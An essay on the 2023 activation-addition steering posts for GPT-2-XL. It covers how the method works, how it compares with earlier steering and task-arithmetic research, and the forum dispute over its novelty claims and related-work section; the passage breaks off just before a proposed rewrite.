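# The 2023 activation steering posts and their prior work: reviewing the literature when research appears on a forum first

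## What the 2023 posts showed and what they claimed was new

Activation steering techniques change what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights. On 13 May 2023, Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and several colleagues posted one such technique on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, linked forums where AI safety researchers often publish results before, or instead of, writing a paper. They found that adding a single vector inside GPT-2-XL, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, could turn a hateful sentence into an affectionate one. One reader called it the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen. Others asked how much of it was new and whether Turner's group had compared it properly with published machine learning research.

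Answering those readers requires knowing what the method does, when each part became public, and exactly what the posts said about earlier work.

### How activation addition works

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The computation passes through a stack of layers (GPT-2-XL has 48). It uses weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input, to produce activations, which are the intermediate results for a particular input.

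GPT-2-XL is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer has a vector for each token position, called the residual stream, which in GPT-2-XL contains 1,600 numbers. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it, and the model makes its prediction from the vector after the last layer.

A steering vector is a vector that someone adds to these activations in order to change the output. The method in the May post, activation addition (later ActAdd for short), gets its steering vector from a pair of contrasting prompts. The authors' lead example used "Love" and "Hate":

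1. Run the model on the prompt "Love" and record the residual stream just before layer 6.
2. Do the same for the prompt "Hate".
3. Subtract the second recording from the first, position by position.
4. Multiply the difference by a coefficient, here 5.
5. Start an ordinary run on the text to be steered, "I hate you because". Just before layer 6, add the scaled difference to the residual stream, then let the remaining layers finish as usual.

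Writing h(x) for the residual stream just before layer 6 on input x, the whole intervention is

h′ = h("I hate you because") + 5 × [h("Love") − h("Hate")]

The vector directly changes only one position in the steered sentence. GPT-2 receives a special marker at the start of every prompt, so "Love" and "Hate" each occupy two positions, the marker and the word. A position in GPT-2 cannot draw on later positions, so the activations at the marker are identical for both prompts and subtracting them gives zero. The vector is therefore nonzero only at the next position, which is the word "I" in the steered sentence. It affects later words because later layers use the activations at that position.

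Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued the sentence with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

Turner and colleagues reported that subtracting a second prompt preserved the model's abilities better than adding "Love" alone, and that even subtracting the activations for a blank space helped. Turner said in the comments that this claim came from early testing and that he had no experiment to cite. A reader who ran a blind trial on himself found almost no difference. He judged the output from "Love" alone more loving 15 times and the output from the pair more loving 12 times, and he rated the two equally coherent.

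The rest of the demonstrations covered a wide range. A vector from "Bush did 9/11 because" minus a blank space, added before layer 23, led the model to write that Barack Obama "was born in a secret CIA prison". Another, built from two sentences that put the Eiffel Tower in Rome and in France, sent the model's tourists to the Vatican. The authors said they had picked the best of three completions for display, and they printed failures too: about an hour of trying did not get them a vector that made the model speak French. (A reader then managed something close on a smaller GPT-2 by adding up many half-English, half-French sentences, though the French was gibberish.)

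Striking samples are easy to select, so the perplexity measurements made with a "wedding" vector matter more. Perplexity is a standard score of how badly a model predicts a given text, so lower is better. Dividing the altered model's perplexity by the unaltered model's gives a ratio, and a ratio below 1 means that the change improved prediction. The obvious alternative was to put the word in front of the text as a prompt, which takes no effort.

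| Change to the model's run | Ratio on wedding text | Ratio on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the wedding vector | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| Prepending the word | 0.890 | 1.132 |

On wedding text, the vector and the one-word prompt lowered perplexity by similar amounts, 12.5% and 11%. On text about other topics, the prompt made the model's predictions worse, raising perplexity by 13.2%, while the vector barely changed it. This is decent evidence that the vector shifted the topic without general damage, at least for one topic in one model. It doesn't show whether ActAdd beats earlier ways of making steering vectors, because the comparison was with a prompt.

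### From the maze agent to the preprint

The idea came from work on a much smaller network that did not process language. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), Turner, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that steers a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. They gave it two images of the same maze, one with the cheese and one without, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. In their simplified example with only two activations, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without give a "cheese vector" of (1, 1). The real vector had 32,768 entries. When they subtracted it from the network's activations at every step, the mouse ignored the cheese most of the time.

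The researchers computed the vector with the mouse at its starting square and then subtracted it wherever the mouse went, so the subtraction did not simply restore the no-cheese activations. Random numbers of similar size broke the mouse's navigation instead of redirecting it. The vector worked in another maze only if the cheese was in the same place or nearby, and adding it instead of subtracting it had little effect.

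From this the team proposed the "algebraic value-editing conjecture", that one could change deep properties of a model by, for instance, running it on prompts for nice and not-nice completions, taking the difference in activations as a "niceness vector", and adding that vector to later runs. This is the ActAdd recipe, and the team proposed it about two months before posting the GPT-2-XL results. For language models it was still a conjecture, because the post's experiments were all on the maze network. The post also gives Turner's confidence that such edits would work on language models. He started at 60%, dropped to 35% on 4 March after some other vectors failed on the maze agent, and rose to 65% on 9 March because of new results and "learning about related work in this vein". Turner later recalled that he had tried the cheese vector and written down the 60% in January.

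The maze post appeared between 9 March 2023, the date of its latest forecast, and 20 March, when a weekly forum digest linked to it. A second maze post, on 31 March, presented a vector that drew the mouse to the top-right corner. The GPT-2-XL post appeared on 13 May. The first version of the preprint, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), is dated 20 August, 99 days after the GPT-2-XL post, and the second is dated 1 September. The team then announced the paper on the forum as a full write-up of the GPT-2 work with a few systematic tests added.

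The technique was first called "algebraic value editing" and later "activation addition", so searching for only one name may miss some of the work. The name changed because, as Turner agreed with a reader, nobody could say that the technique was editing a model's values. The May post also introduced the term "activation engineering" for any technique that steers a model by modifying its activations, although such techniques already existed.

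Forum-first research appears as a forum post before there is any preprint or peer review, which raises the question of when it counts as public. The date matters because researchers distinguish prior art, meaning earlier public work that already contains all or part of a claimed contribution, from concurrent work, meaning similar work made public so close in time that nobody expects either group to have built on the other. One machine learning researcher said in the comments that, by the usual convention, work counts as public on the day a standard-sized paper first appears on a preprint server. He added that conferences are stricter and count only published papers as prior art. He worried that any looser rule would reward people for rushing out snippets ahead of careful work.

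The choice of date changes the order in at least one case. In a follow-up to the May post, *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector*, the team pointed to Inference-Time Intervention, a method from another group. It doubled a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, by adding "a similarly computed activation vector". Forum users were discussing the Inference-Time Intervention paper by 12 June 2023. ActAdd came out about a month before that paper if dated by its forum post, but about two months after it if dated by its preprint. Either way, it seems sensible to describe the two as concurrent work.

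The two papers that come up most often in the dispute both clearly precede even the January experiment. Nishant Subramani and colleagues published their work on steering vectors in language models in 2022. In December of that year, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues made public their work on task arithmetic, a method that adds and subtracts differences between a model's fine-tuned and original weights. Subramani and colleagues' paper is prior art for the general idea of steering a language model by adding a vector to its activations. It is harder to say whether task arithmetic contains part of the same contribution, because it changes weights.

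### Three statements about novelty

Turner and colleagues described the novelty of their method in several places in the post, and the descriptions do not claim the same amount.

| Wording in the post | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "not the first to steer language model behavior by adding activation vectors" | Others had already used the general technique | Nothing in the earlier literature; it is a concession |
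| "the first to do so without using machine optimization" | This way of obtaining the vectors is new for language models | A single earlier case of someone steering a language model with vectors obtained without an optimizer |
| "a brand new way to interact with language models" | The whole kind of interaction is new | Any earlier work of the same kind, including the work conceded in the first row |

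The middle statement is the real claim, and a reader can check it. Machine optimization here means an automatic search, such as gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts numbers to reduce some measure of error. Subramani and colleagues found their vectors this way. ActAdd needs only the two runs on the contrasting prompts, so a researcher can try an idea and see the result almost at once, which its developers gave as a main benefit. They still did a good deal of searching by hand to choose the prompts, the layer and the coefficient. This typically took a few minutes per vector, and it could fail, as it did for the French vector.

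The broad statement is hard to reconcile with the concession. If other people had already steered language models by adding activation vectors, then doing so was not a new way to interact with them. The statement holds if "way" means building the vector from a pair of prompts, but a reader new to the area has no reason to read it so narrowly. The post's opening lines, which far more people will have read than the appendix, also used the broad wording, "a new scalable way of interacting with language models". Turner was more careful in his replies to comments, where he described activation engineering as "relatively new, and relatively unexplored", especially in what it might mean for alignment. He also quoted the first two statements to define the team's contribution.

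### What the post cited

Turner and colleagues cited their closest predecessor, although short accounts of this episode often say, wrongly, that they missed it and readers had to point it out. In the appendix on prior work, they call Subramani et al. (2022) the most related work. Turner also wrote in the comments that he had "found and cited two papers" that steer language models by adding activation vectors, one from 2022 and one from 2023. Readers mostly pressed him on other papers, especially task arithmetic, and on the claim to novelty.

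The team had known about both of the disputed 2022 papers for some time. The related-work section of *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* cites Subramani and colleagues for a "steering vector difference" technique that changes the style of a sentence. It also describes task arithmetic as a "dual" version of the team's own method and as complementary to it. In the same post, the line "Who cares about a lit review or some fancy theory" explains why the team ran quick experiments first. The line is easy to quote against them, but they had evidently done some reading by the time they published.

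The GPT-2-XL post may not have cited all the same works on the day it appeared, because Turner edited the appendix in response to comments. Without an archived copy from 13 May, the comments still give a fair picture of the original citations. One early critic thought the related-work section discussed only two works, because a stray formatting break made it seem to end before it turned to older research on word embeddings and image models. Another reader counted around ten works in the section and its footnotes, and Turner later put the total at 14 papers. The two works before the break fit Turner's description of the two papers he had found on steering language models, so the first version very likely cited Subramani and colleagues near the top of the section.

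The post also mentioned task arithmetic, in one sentence of a footnote. Turner explained that an earlier draft had the related work in its main text, and that he had moved some of it out of the way so readers would reach the results sooner. After the complaints, he gave task arithmetic its own paragraph, merged the footnotes into the text and added subheadings.

The comments are less conclusive about when the post first included the concession that the team was "not the first", which appears near the top under the heading "Summary of relationship to prior work". When Turner quoted that summary in a reply to a reader, he called the related-work appendix "newly updated" but did not say the same of the summary. This suggests, but does not prove, that the concession was already in the post when the argument began.

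## Comparing the method with earlier ones

It is more useful to compare these methods by where their vectors come from, what the vectors are added to, and how much data and computation they take than by name. Researchers have used "steering" for methods that change a model's activations and for methods that change its weights, and some of the methods most similar to ActAdd aren't called steering methods. ActAdd computes its vector from a pair of prompts, using two runs of the model, and adds it to the residual stream at one layer.

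### Steering vectors found by gradient descent

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, wanted to know whether a trained model would produce any given sentence if someone added the right vector to its activations. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters and 12 layers, and kept its weights frozen. For a target sentence with tokens x₁ to x_T, they looked for the vector z that maximizes

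log p(x₁ | z) + log p(x₂ | x₁, z) + … + log p(x_T | x₁ … x_T₋₁, z)

The vector z should make each token of the sentence as probable as possible given the tokens before it. They started with random numbers and improved them by gradient descent. At each step, they added z to the activations, ran the model on the sentence, calculated how a small change to each of z's 768 numbers would affect those probabilities, and adjusted z slightly in the direction that raised them. Every sentence needed its own search. To test a finished vector, they gave the model only that vector and a start marker, and had it output the most probable token at each step.

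They scored the results with BLEU, a measure from machine translation. It counts how many of the one- to four-word sequences in the output also occur in a reference text, and it penalizes output that is too short. A perfect match scores 100. On sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia, the score was 100 when they added the vector after the attention step of layer 6 at every position, and 99.8 when they added it there only at the first position. The score was 34 when they added the vector to the model's input embeddings and below 7 when they added it just before the output.

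A vector of 768 numbers can hold a lot of information, so Subramani and colleagues tested whether it simply stored the sentence. They recovered strings of random tokens less well than sentences from books, so recovery depended at least partly on what the model had learned about language.

They then did arithmetic with the learned vectors to change the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp. They took 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, found a vector for each, and averaged the vectors within each group. To make a negative sentence positive, they computed

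new z = z(sentence) + λ × [average z(positive) − average z(negative)]

and let the model write from the new vector. With λ at 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". In the other direction, "the taste is excellent!" became "the taste is unpleasant" at 2, but at 1.5 the model got stuck repeating "bitter taste". Judged by a sentiment classifier and by overlap with the original sentence, the method did about as well as an earlier system that its developers had trained for the task with labelled data. It stayed competitive with only 10 examples per group. Methods borrowed from unsupervised machine translation did much better, though on a different test set.

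This subtraction is the step that most resembles ActAdd. Both methods take the difference between two opposed examples, scale it and add it to the activations. But the Yelp experiment used a separate run of gradient descent to learn each vector, including the one for the sentence to be rewritten, whereas ActAdd subtracts activations that the model produces anyway. Replacing the learned vectors with recorded activations and cutting each group to a single prompt would turn the bracket in the formula into ActAdd's. The change to the formula is small, but nobody could have known without trying it that raw activations would work.

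### Other sources of vectors

Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, changed what a model treats as true of a person or thing. To make GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, treat John as an oboist, they ran it on the words "plays the oboe", averaged the activations, and computed

new h(John) = h(John) + W · h("plays the oboe") + b

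They learned the matrix W and the vector b by gradient descent, so that the model would complete "John went to work at" with "the concert hall". For a test on occupations, they trained on 5,000 examples. GPT-J's accuracy in giving the right occupation rose from 55% to 71% when the prompt included a sentence about the person, and from 5% to 66% when it included only a name.

This equation is very close to ActAdd's. It becomes the ActAdd formula at a single position if W multiplies by 5, the attribute text is "Love", and b is −5 × h("Hate"). Hernandez and colleagues learned W and b from data, while Turner's group chose the equivalent values by hand.

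In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) used gradients to steer GPT-2 as it generated text. They used a word list or a small classifier to score how well the text fit a topic or sentiment. Before each new token, they computed the gradient of that score and used it to shift the keys and values, which are activations the model stores at earlier tokens and uses when processing later ones. They repeated the shift 3 to 10 times per token and penalized large departures from the original model's predictions to keep the text fluent. The method doesn't produce a reusable vector, because each shift depends on the text so far.

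Plain subtraction has a longer history in image generation. Anders Larsen and colleagues in 2015 and Tom White in 2016 worked with models that turn a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called its latent code, and turn such codes back into pictures. Subtracting the average code of unsmiling faces from the average code of smiling ones gives a "smile vector", and adding it to another face's code makes that face smile. Apart from the averaging, ActAdd uses the same method in a different kind of model.

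Task arithmetic applies subtraction to weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned a model, meaning that they trained it further on one task, and then subtracted the original weights θ_pre from the fine-tuned weights θ_ft:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

θ_new = θ_pre + λτ

Adding a task vector with a negative scaling coefficient λ moves the model away from the task. In "Editing Models with Task Arithmetic", Ilharco et al. fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original weights. This cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left toxicity unchanged, and fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced it only to 1.8%.

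| Method | Where the vector comes from | What it changes | Data and computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence steering vectors | Gradient descent on the vector itself | Activations | The target sentence, and one search per sentence |
| Sentiment offset | Difference between averages of learned vectors | The learned vector of the sentence to rewrite | 100 labelled sentences per group, with a search for each |
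| Fact editing in GPT-J | Activations on a description, passed through a learned map | Activations at one token and one layer | 5,000 training examples in the occupation test |
| Plug and play | Gradient of a topic or sentiment score | Stored keys and values | A word list or labelled text, and 3 to 10 updates per token |
| Smile vector | Difference between average latent codes | An image's latent code | Labelled images, each encoded once |
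| Task arithmetic | Fine-tuned weights minus original weights | Weights | A dataset and a fine-tuning run, then no extra cost |
| ActAdd | Difference between activations on two prompts | Residual stream at one layer | Two prompts, two runs and some searching by hand |

### One small example, three vectors

Suppose a toy model represents a text as two numbers and multiplies each by a weight to get two activations, h₁ and h₂. Both weights are 1. The rest of the model computes 2h₁ + h₂ as a score for how affectionate the output will be. The text to steer has activations (1, 1), so its score is 3, and the aim is to raise it to 6.

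The subtraction method starts from a pair of prompts. If "Love" gives the activations (3, 1) and "Hate" gives (1, 2), their difference is (2, −1). Adding this to (1, 1) gives (3, 0), which scores 6.

Gradient descent instead starts from the target score of 6 and adjusts a vector, initially (0, 0), to reduce ½(6 − score)². The score is 3 too low, and it rises by 2 for each unit of h₁ and by 1 for each unit of h₂, so the direction of steepest improvement is 3 × (2, 1) = (6, 3). A step of 0.2 times this changes the vector to (1.2, 0.6). Adding it to the activations gives (2.2, 1.6), which also score 6.

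A weight difference applies the same step to the weights. They go from (1, 1) to (2.2, 1.6), a difference of (1.2, 0.6), and the score is again 6. The three methods give different results on a second text, which the model represents as (2, 2).

| Method | Vector | Score on (1, 1) | Score on (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | none | 3 | 6 |
| Subtraction | (2, −1) | 6 | 9 |
| Gradient descent on a vector | (1.2, 0.6) | 6 | 9 |
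| Weight difference | (1.2, 0.6) | 6 | 12 |

The subtracted vector includes everything that differs between the two prompts, even a second number that lowers the score, while the learned vector includes only what raises the score. The weight difference happens to have the same numbers as the learned vector, but the model multiplies weights by the input, so the weight difference has twice the effect on the second text.

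### Is averaging just one gradient step?

Critics in the comments argued that all these methods are variations on one idea. They said that averaging activations is more or less the same as taking one step of gradient descent, and that an idea that works on activations usually works on weights too.

For a linear objective, the point about averaging is exactly right. Let a be the average activations on examples of what one wants and b the average on examples of what one doesn't want. Look for a vector v that maximizes

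J(v) = v · a − v · b

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The gradient of J with respect to v is a − b, whatever v is. Starting from zero, one step of size c gives v = c(a − b). With one prompt on each side and c = 5, that is the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. The same direction comes out of the first step in training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's activations, if the training uses logistic regression, starts from zero and has equal numbers of examples on each side.

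But J only measures how well v separates two sets of activations. Steering is meant to change the text a model produces, and log p(text | h + z) depends on every layer after the one where z is added. Two models that are identical up to that layer and different afterwards would give the same ActAdd vector but, in general, different gradients.

Adding the subtracted vector can even lower the score it is meant to raise. If the toy model's score is h₁ × h₂ instead, "Love" scores 3 and "Hate" scores 2, so the prompts are still in the right order. The text to steer is at (1, 1) and scores 1. Adding (2, −1) lowers its score to 3 × 0 = 0. The gradient there is (1, 1), and half a step along it raises the score to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

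Research on weights has found similar limits to linear explanations. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) reports that task arithmetic worked better in linear approximations of CLIP models, which match images with text. However, the linear approximation could not fully explain why task arithmetic works in the original models.

The critics are also partly right about weights. A layer's bias is part of its weights, and the model adds it at every position regardless of the input, so adding one fixed vector at every position is the same as editing a bias. But ActAdd usually changes only the first few positions, and most weight changes have effects that vary with the input, as in the last column of the toy example.

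Turner's side replied that task arithmetic requires fine-tuning and ActAdd does not. That difference doesn't rule out a family resemblance, but needing no training data or training run is a practical advantage. ActAdd seems to belong to an existing family of methods while requiring less data and compute. Its vector generally differs from a learned one, so the algebra can't show which steers better.

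### Was it the first without optimization?

Two earlier studies that used probes come close to refuting the post's claim to be the first without machine optimization, but neither does, because both used an optimizer to train the probes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts how Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe in 2018 to read from a model's activations whether a verb should be singular or plural. They then shifted the activations to move the probe's answer towards the correct one, which improved the model's own accuracy. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) trained linear classifiers as probes on BERT, a model that fills in missing words, to tell whether a word was inside a relative clause. They pushed a word's activations across the classifiers' boundary, let the remaining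 layers run, and measured whether BERT then chose "is" or "are".

Work on multilingual BERT is a stronger counterexample to the post's claim of novelty. *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT* (2020) defines a "mean difference shift", a layer's average activations on one language minus its average on another, and uses it to move representations between languages. *Looking for Clues of Language in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization* (2020) reports that after a similar shift, the model took in an English sentence and output one with a similar meaning in another language. Averaging requires no optimizer. Turner's group could answer that BERT fills gaps and doesn't write continuations, but the post said "language model" without that restriction. *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) is a weaker counterexample because, after subtracting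 one language's average and adding another's, it looks up the nearest word directly instead of running the result through the model's layers.

The gap-filling defence doesn't work against Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, because they steered GPT-2. Part of each transformer layer adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the residual stream:

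m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

The vectors v are weights, and the coefficients m depend on the input. Geva and colleagues worked out which words each vector makes more likely, then hand-picked ten vectors that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank". This took less than five minutes. They then set those ten coefficients to 3 for every input, which amounts to adding (3 − m)v to the residual stream for each vector. On 1,225 prompts that tend to draw out very toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. When they chose the vectors with an automatic toxicity grader instead, the share fell only to 52.7%.

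This paper came out in March 2022, 14 months before the forum post, so the post's claim to be first looks false if taken literally. The paper's vectors are the model's own weights, which come from training, a form of optimization. That doesn't set them apart from ActAdd, because the activations it subtracts come from the same kind of training. The amount added also varies with the input, but that has no bearing on whether anyone used an optimizer. A narrower claim is consistent with all of these cases, namely that the team were the first to take the difference between a text-writing model's activations on two prompts and add it to another run. That claim would have been enough to justify the post.

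### How to search for earlier work

Searching for "activation addition" or "steering vector" would have missed most of these papers. It helps to start by searching for several descriptions of what the method does that don't use its new name, such as "change a language model's internal vectors to control its output". This can find work like the paper by Geva and colleagues. Its title doesn't mention steering or activations, and it calls the quantities it changes "sub-updates", but the researchers say in the abstract that they used their findings for "controlling LM predictions".

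The next search covers models other than language models. For images, it turns up smile vectors and more recent work, such as *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023), which uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. Wang, Gui and colleagues took the difference between the model's internal representations of prompts such as "a man" and "a woman" to find the part that encodes sex, then changed only that part. Their paper appeared in February 2023, three months before the GPT-2-XL post, and like the post, it builds its edits from differences between prompts.

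Researchers in other fields may have different names for the operation because they used it for a different purpose. Fairness researchers speak of "debiasing". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) removes a gender direction from word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words, so that the embeddings no longer produce analogies like "midwife is to doctor". Linguists speak of "counterfactual" representations, and translation researchers speak of "language vectors". A search that uses only AI alignment terms will find none of this work.

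Once a few relevant papers have turned up, their references lead to earlier work. Wang and colleagues cite the debiasing paper as an example of concepts encoded as directions. Dathathri and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Subramani and others had already steered a language model to recover arbitrary sentences. Looking for later papers that cite a known one is just as useful. The 2022 steering-vector paper by Subramani and colleagues and the paper by Hernandez and colleagues both cite the plug-and-play paper, so anyone who checked its later citations could have found both. Hernandez and colleagues don't mention the 2022 steering-vector paper in their related-work section, so academic authors can miss closely related work too.

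## Stating the relation to earlier work and answering readers

Commenters on the GPT-2-XL post argued at length about task arithmetic, largely because the post's comparison with it was hard to find and explained very little.

### The argument in the comments

The exchange began when Dan H asked whether "these sorts of posts" could have more thorough related-work sections. He wrote that empirical papers usually mention at least ten works there. He later updated his comment to say that he had spent many minutes looking for a discussion of task arithmetic before finding one sentence about it in a footnote.

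Habryka, a LessWrong moderator who had counted around ten works, said he didn't understand the complaint. He didn't know the literature well enough to judge whether anything crucial was missing, but he thought the amount was adequate and readers could add other papers in the comments.

Dan H replied that the total number of citations wasn't what mattered. A related-work section puts the comparisons in one place so that busy readers can quickly see what is new, and peer reviewers usually penalize authors who bury a relevant paper elsewhere. A reader he called Daniel then worked out that the stray formatting break had misled Dan H, who agreed but said that the works after the break were much older and that the comparison he wanted was still missing.

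He also asked whether the difference between changing activations and changing weights was big. Another reader said it was, because ActAdd needs much less data and computation. Dan H asked whether it also performed worse, and someone agreed that a reviewer could sensibly request a direct test, for instance on reducing toxic text.

Habryka objected that Dan H's own papers were no more thorough, and linked to one whose related-work section gave each paper half a sentence at most. Dan H answered that how deeply a paper discusses earlier work should depend on how similar that work is. In another of his papers, he had used two paragraphs to contrast the method with the two most similar ones and about half the paper to compare it with them.

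A second critic, jsteinhardt, joined in after Turner added a paragraph on task arithmetic to the post. He said he still couldn't tell whether the two methods were basically the same and was assuming they were. He also complained that a moderator was nitpicking the only person to raise an important point. Turner replied that the methods were very different, offered a clearer version of the paragraph, and asked what the important point was. He added that he had written the section with jsteinhardt's earlier criticism of LessWrong posts in mind.

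In 2022 or earlier, jsteinhardt wrote that he read almost none of the forum's AI posts because, when one looked familiar, he couldn't quickly tell whether the author had something new to say, was explaining a known idea better, or was reinventing it without realizing. He wanted authors to state what they were building on and what was new.

He then spent about an hour setting out the literature as he saw it. He listed work on activation vectors in image models, on controlling generated text, and on editing a language model's activations by swapping them between runs or moving them along a probe's direction. He thought Turner had cited most of this and that Dan H had focused too much on task arithmetic. He mainly objected that Turner's group had adapted "some well-explored ideas" to a use they cared about but had worded the post as if it presented something entirely new. Turner thanked him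 and said the comment would probably improve both the post and the upcoming paper.

### What Turner's group changed

| What readers raised | What happened to the post |
|---|---|
| Some related work was in footnotes | Turner moved it into the appendix |
| The section seemed to stop after two works | He removed the break and added subheadings |
| Task arithmetic had one sentence in a footnote | He gave it a paragraph in the appendix |
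| The new paragraph was still unclear | He drafted two more sentences in a comment, but they aren't in the post |
| Geva and colleagues had steered GPT-2 without an optimizer | The appendix doesn't mention them, and the claim to be first is unchanged |
| "A new way of interacting with LLMs" was misleading | The phrase is still a heading |

The changes made the earlier work easier to find but barely changed the claims of novelty. As of June 2026, the post's conclusion still included the phrase "brand new way". A smaller edit did soften one claim, since Turner first wrote that the post explained the advantages his approach "has" over fine-tuning, and the appendix now reads "may have".

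The two missing sentences explained simply that activation addition adds a vector while the model runs, without changing the weights. This was the basic fact jsteinhardt had been unable to get from the paragraph.

Turner's most informative comparison is also in the comments, in a separate exchange about task arithmetic. In the post, he wrote only that task arithmetic "seems interesting" and requires fine-tuning. In the comments, he called it exciting and described an advantage that his appendix leaves out. If researchers can train a model to be less honest, they may be able to subtract the resulting weight difference to make it more honest, even where training for honesty directly wouldn't work. He also said that activation additions would probably matter less than task arithmetic if they turned out to change only superficial style.

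### Did the wording mislead anyone?

jsteinhardt offered one example of a reader who might have been misled. It was Thomas Kwa who had called the post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment, and he also said that it lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by around one percentage point.

Kwa's explanation of his praise supports the worry only in part. He said he didn't necessarily mean that the post was the largest advance over earlier work, and that there had probably been bigger ones. He liked the prospect of fine control over a model's internals and the research questions this opened up. When a reader pressed him on task arithmetic, he replied that he had thought briefly about the paper and was "very impressed by it as well". He still leaned towards activations, but was fairly uncertain. On 25 May he edited his original comment. He now said that reinforcement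 learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, was more impressive for what it gets systems to do. He kept the post in his all-time top ten because he thought it had opened up more promising directions.

So learning about task arithmetic didn't change his mind much, and his edit doesn't mention novelty. But he had written that no other work he had seen matched the post's promise, and nothing in his comments suggests that he had seen the earlier papers on steering activations. He may have credited this post with promise that belonged to a whole line of research. This is the mistake jsteinhardt was worried about, but we can't tell from one enthusiastic reader how common it was.

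### How much related work does a forum post need?

Dan H wanted roughly what a conference reviewer would want, which is one coherent section that explains how the method differs conceptually from earlier ones and compares it experimentally with those that are very similar. This matters more on a forum than at a conference, because fewer readers know the literature. He had seen a good number of papers in the past year that steered models with this kind of arithmetic, but he expected many LessWrong readers to be new to it. The main objection is that getting someone else's method to run well takes time, and a team that has to do this before posting will post later or not at all. His own rule that more similar work should get a deeper comparison removes much of this work, since only a few earlier papers will be similar enough to need more than a sentence.

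Habryka's approach was to accept a reasonable set of citations and let readers fill the gaps. Readers did this quite well, suggesting work by Geva and colleagues, the concept algebra paper, the 2016 paper on debiasing word embeddings and a method that trains a small network to produce steering vectors for an image model. Two or three peer reviewers might not have thought of all these. However, the post has more than 60 comments, and many readers will never get to the one about Geva and colleagues, which bears directly on the post's claim to be first. That claim stayed in the post. The approach also depends on experts taking part, and jsteinhardt believed that most had given up on the forum or didn't think it was worth their time.

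Another moderator, probably Raemon, suggested treating a post as a submission to a journal instead of a finished paper. "You missed X" then becomes an ordinary reviewer's comment, and the author revises. This fairly describes how the appendix improved. But a forum post is public before anyone reviews it, and nobody has to approve the revision, whereas a journal editor can hold a submission back until the author has dealt with the reviewers' comments. The moderator admitted that LessWrong doesn't do enough to mark finished work. The closest it has is a yearly review of older posts, and this post, from May 2023, became eligible only at the end of 2024.

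Some people objected to comparing forum posts with journal papers, and one commenter found it "kind of silly" to hold posts to the standard of peer review. In a later dispute about a post on how language models refuse requests, AI safety researcher Nina Panickssery agreed that a paper on the subject should cite the earlier work that a critic had named. But she argued that people should be free to post research updates without a complete literature review, because there are so many papers and posts on similar methods. She also listed what the post had added, such as testing many models and removing a direction at every layer instead of steering at one.

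The case for a lower bar is strong when authors only want to share results. If they had to finish a literature review first, readers would see fewer early results and probably fewer failures, like the French vector. The case is much weaker when authors claim to be first, since readers will reasonably assume they have checked. It seems better to let the amount of related work depend on how much novelty authors claim than on where they publish. By that standard, Turner's group needed to either compare their work thoroughly with earlier work or claim less.

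Requiring a related work section doesn't ensure that anyone reads the papers it cites. *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* (2026) explains why a researcher who pushed for such sections on LessWrong in 2022 has partly changed their mind. The researcher had hoped that writing the section would make people read the literature, and that following academic customs would help them work with academics. AI safety has since become more academic, so there is less need to push. The researcher was also discouraged, as a conference reviewer, to find that many sections misrepresented the papers they cited or suggested that their writers had read only the abstracts. Language models now let people write the section with even less reading. The researcher still thinks knowing the surrounding work is valuable, but now believes that many junior researchers lack the skills to read papers quickly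 and check that they have understood them. Teaching those skills, or writing literature reviews for others to use, may therefore do more good than another formal requirement.

This is one person's impression, but it fits the case of the May post, which had a related-work section and still left a specialist unable to tell two methods apart.

### How to write the comparison

The post explains its relation to the work of Subramani and colleagues well. Turner's group describe what the earlier team did, admit that the results are "highly similar to ours in many ways", and then say that ActAdd differs by finding its vectors without optimization. They explain that this is interesting because, if simple subtraction works, the model's activations must already contain some kind of linear structure, whereas a vector found by optimization is weaker evidence of that.

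The paragraph on task arithmetic lacks most of this. It calls the earlier method a "dual" version of activation addition, which won't mean much to someone who doesn't already understand both, and it refers readers to another section for the advantages. A more useful version might be:

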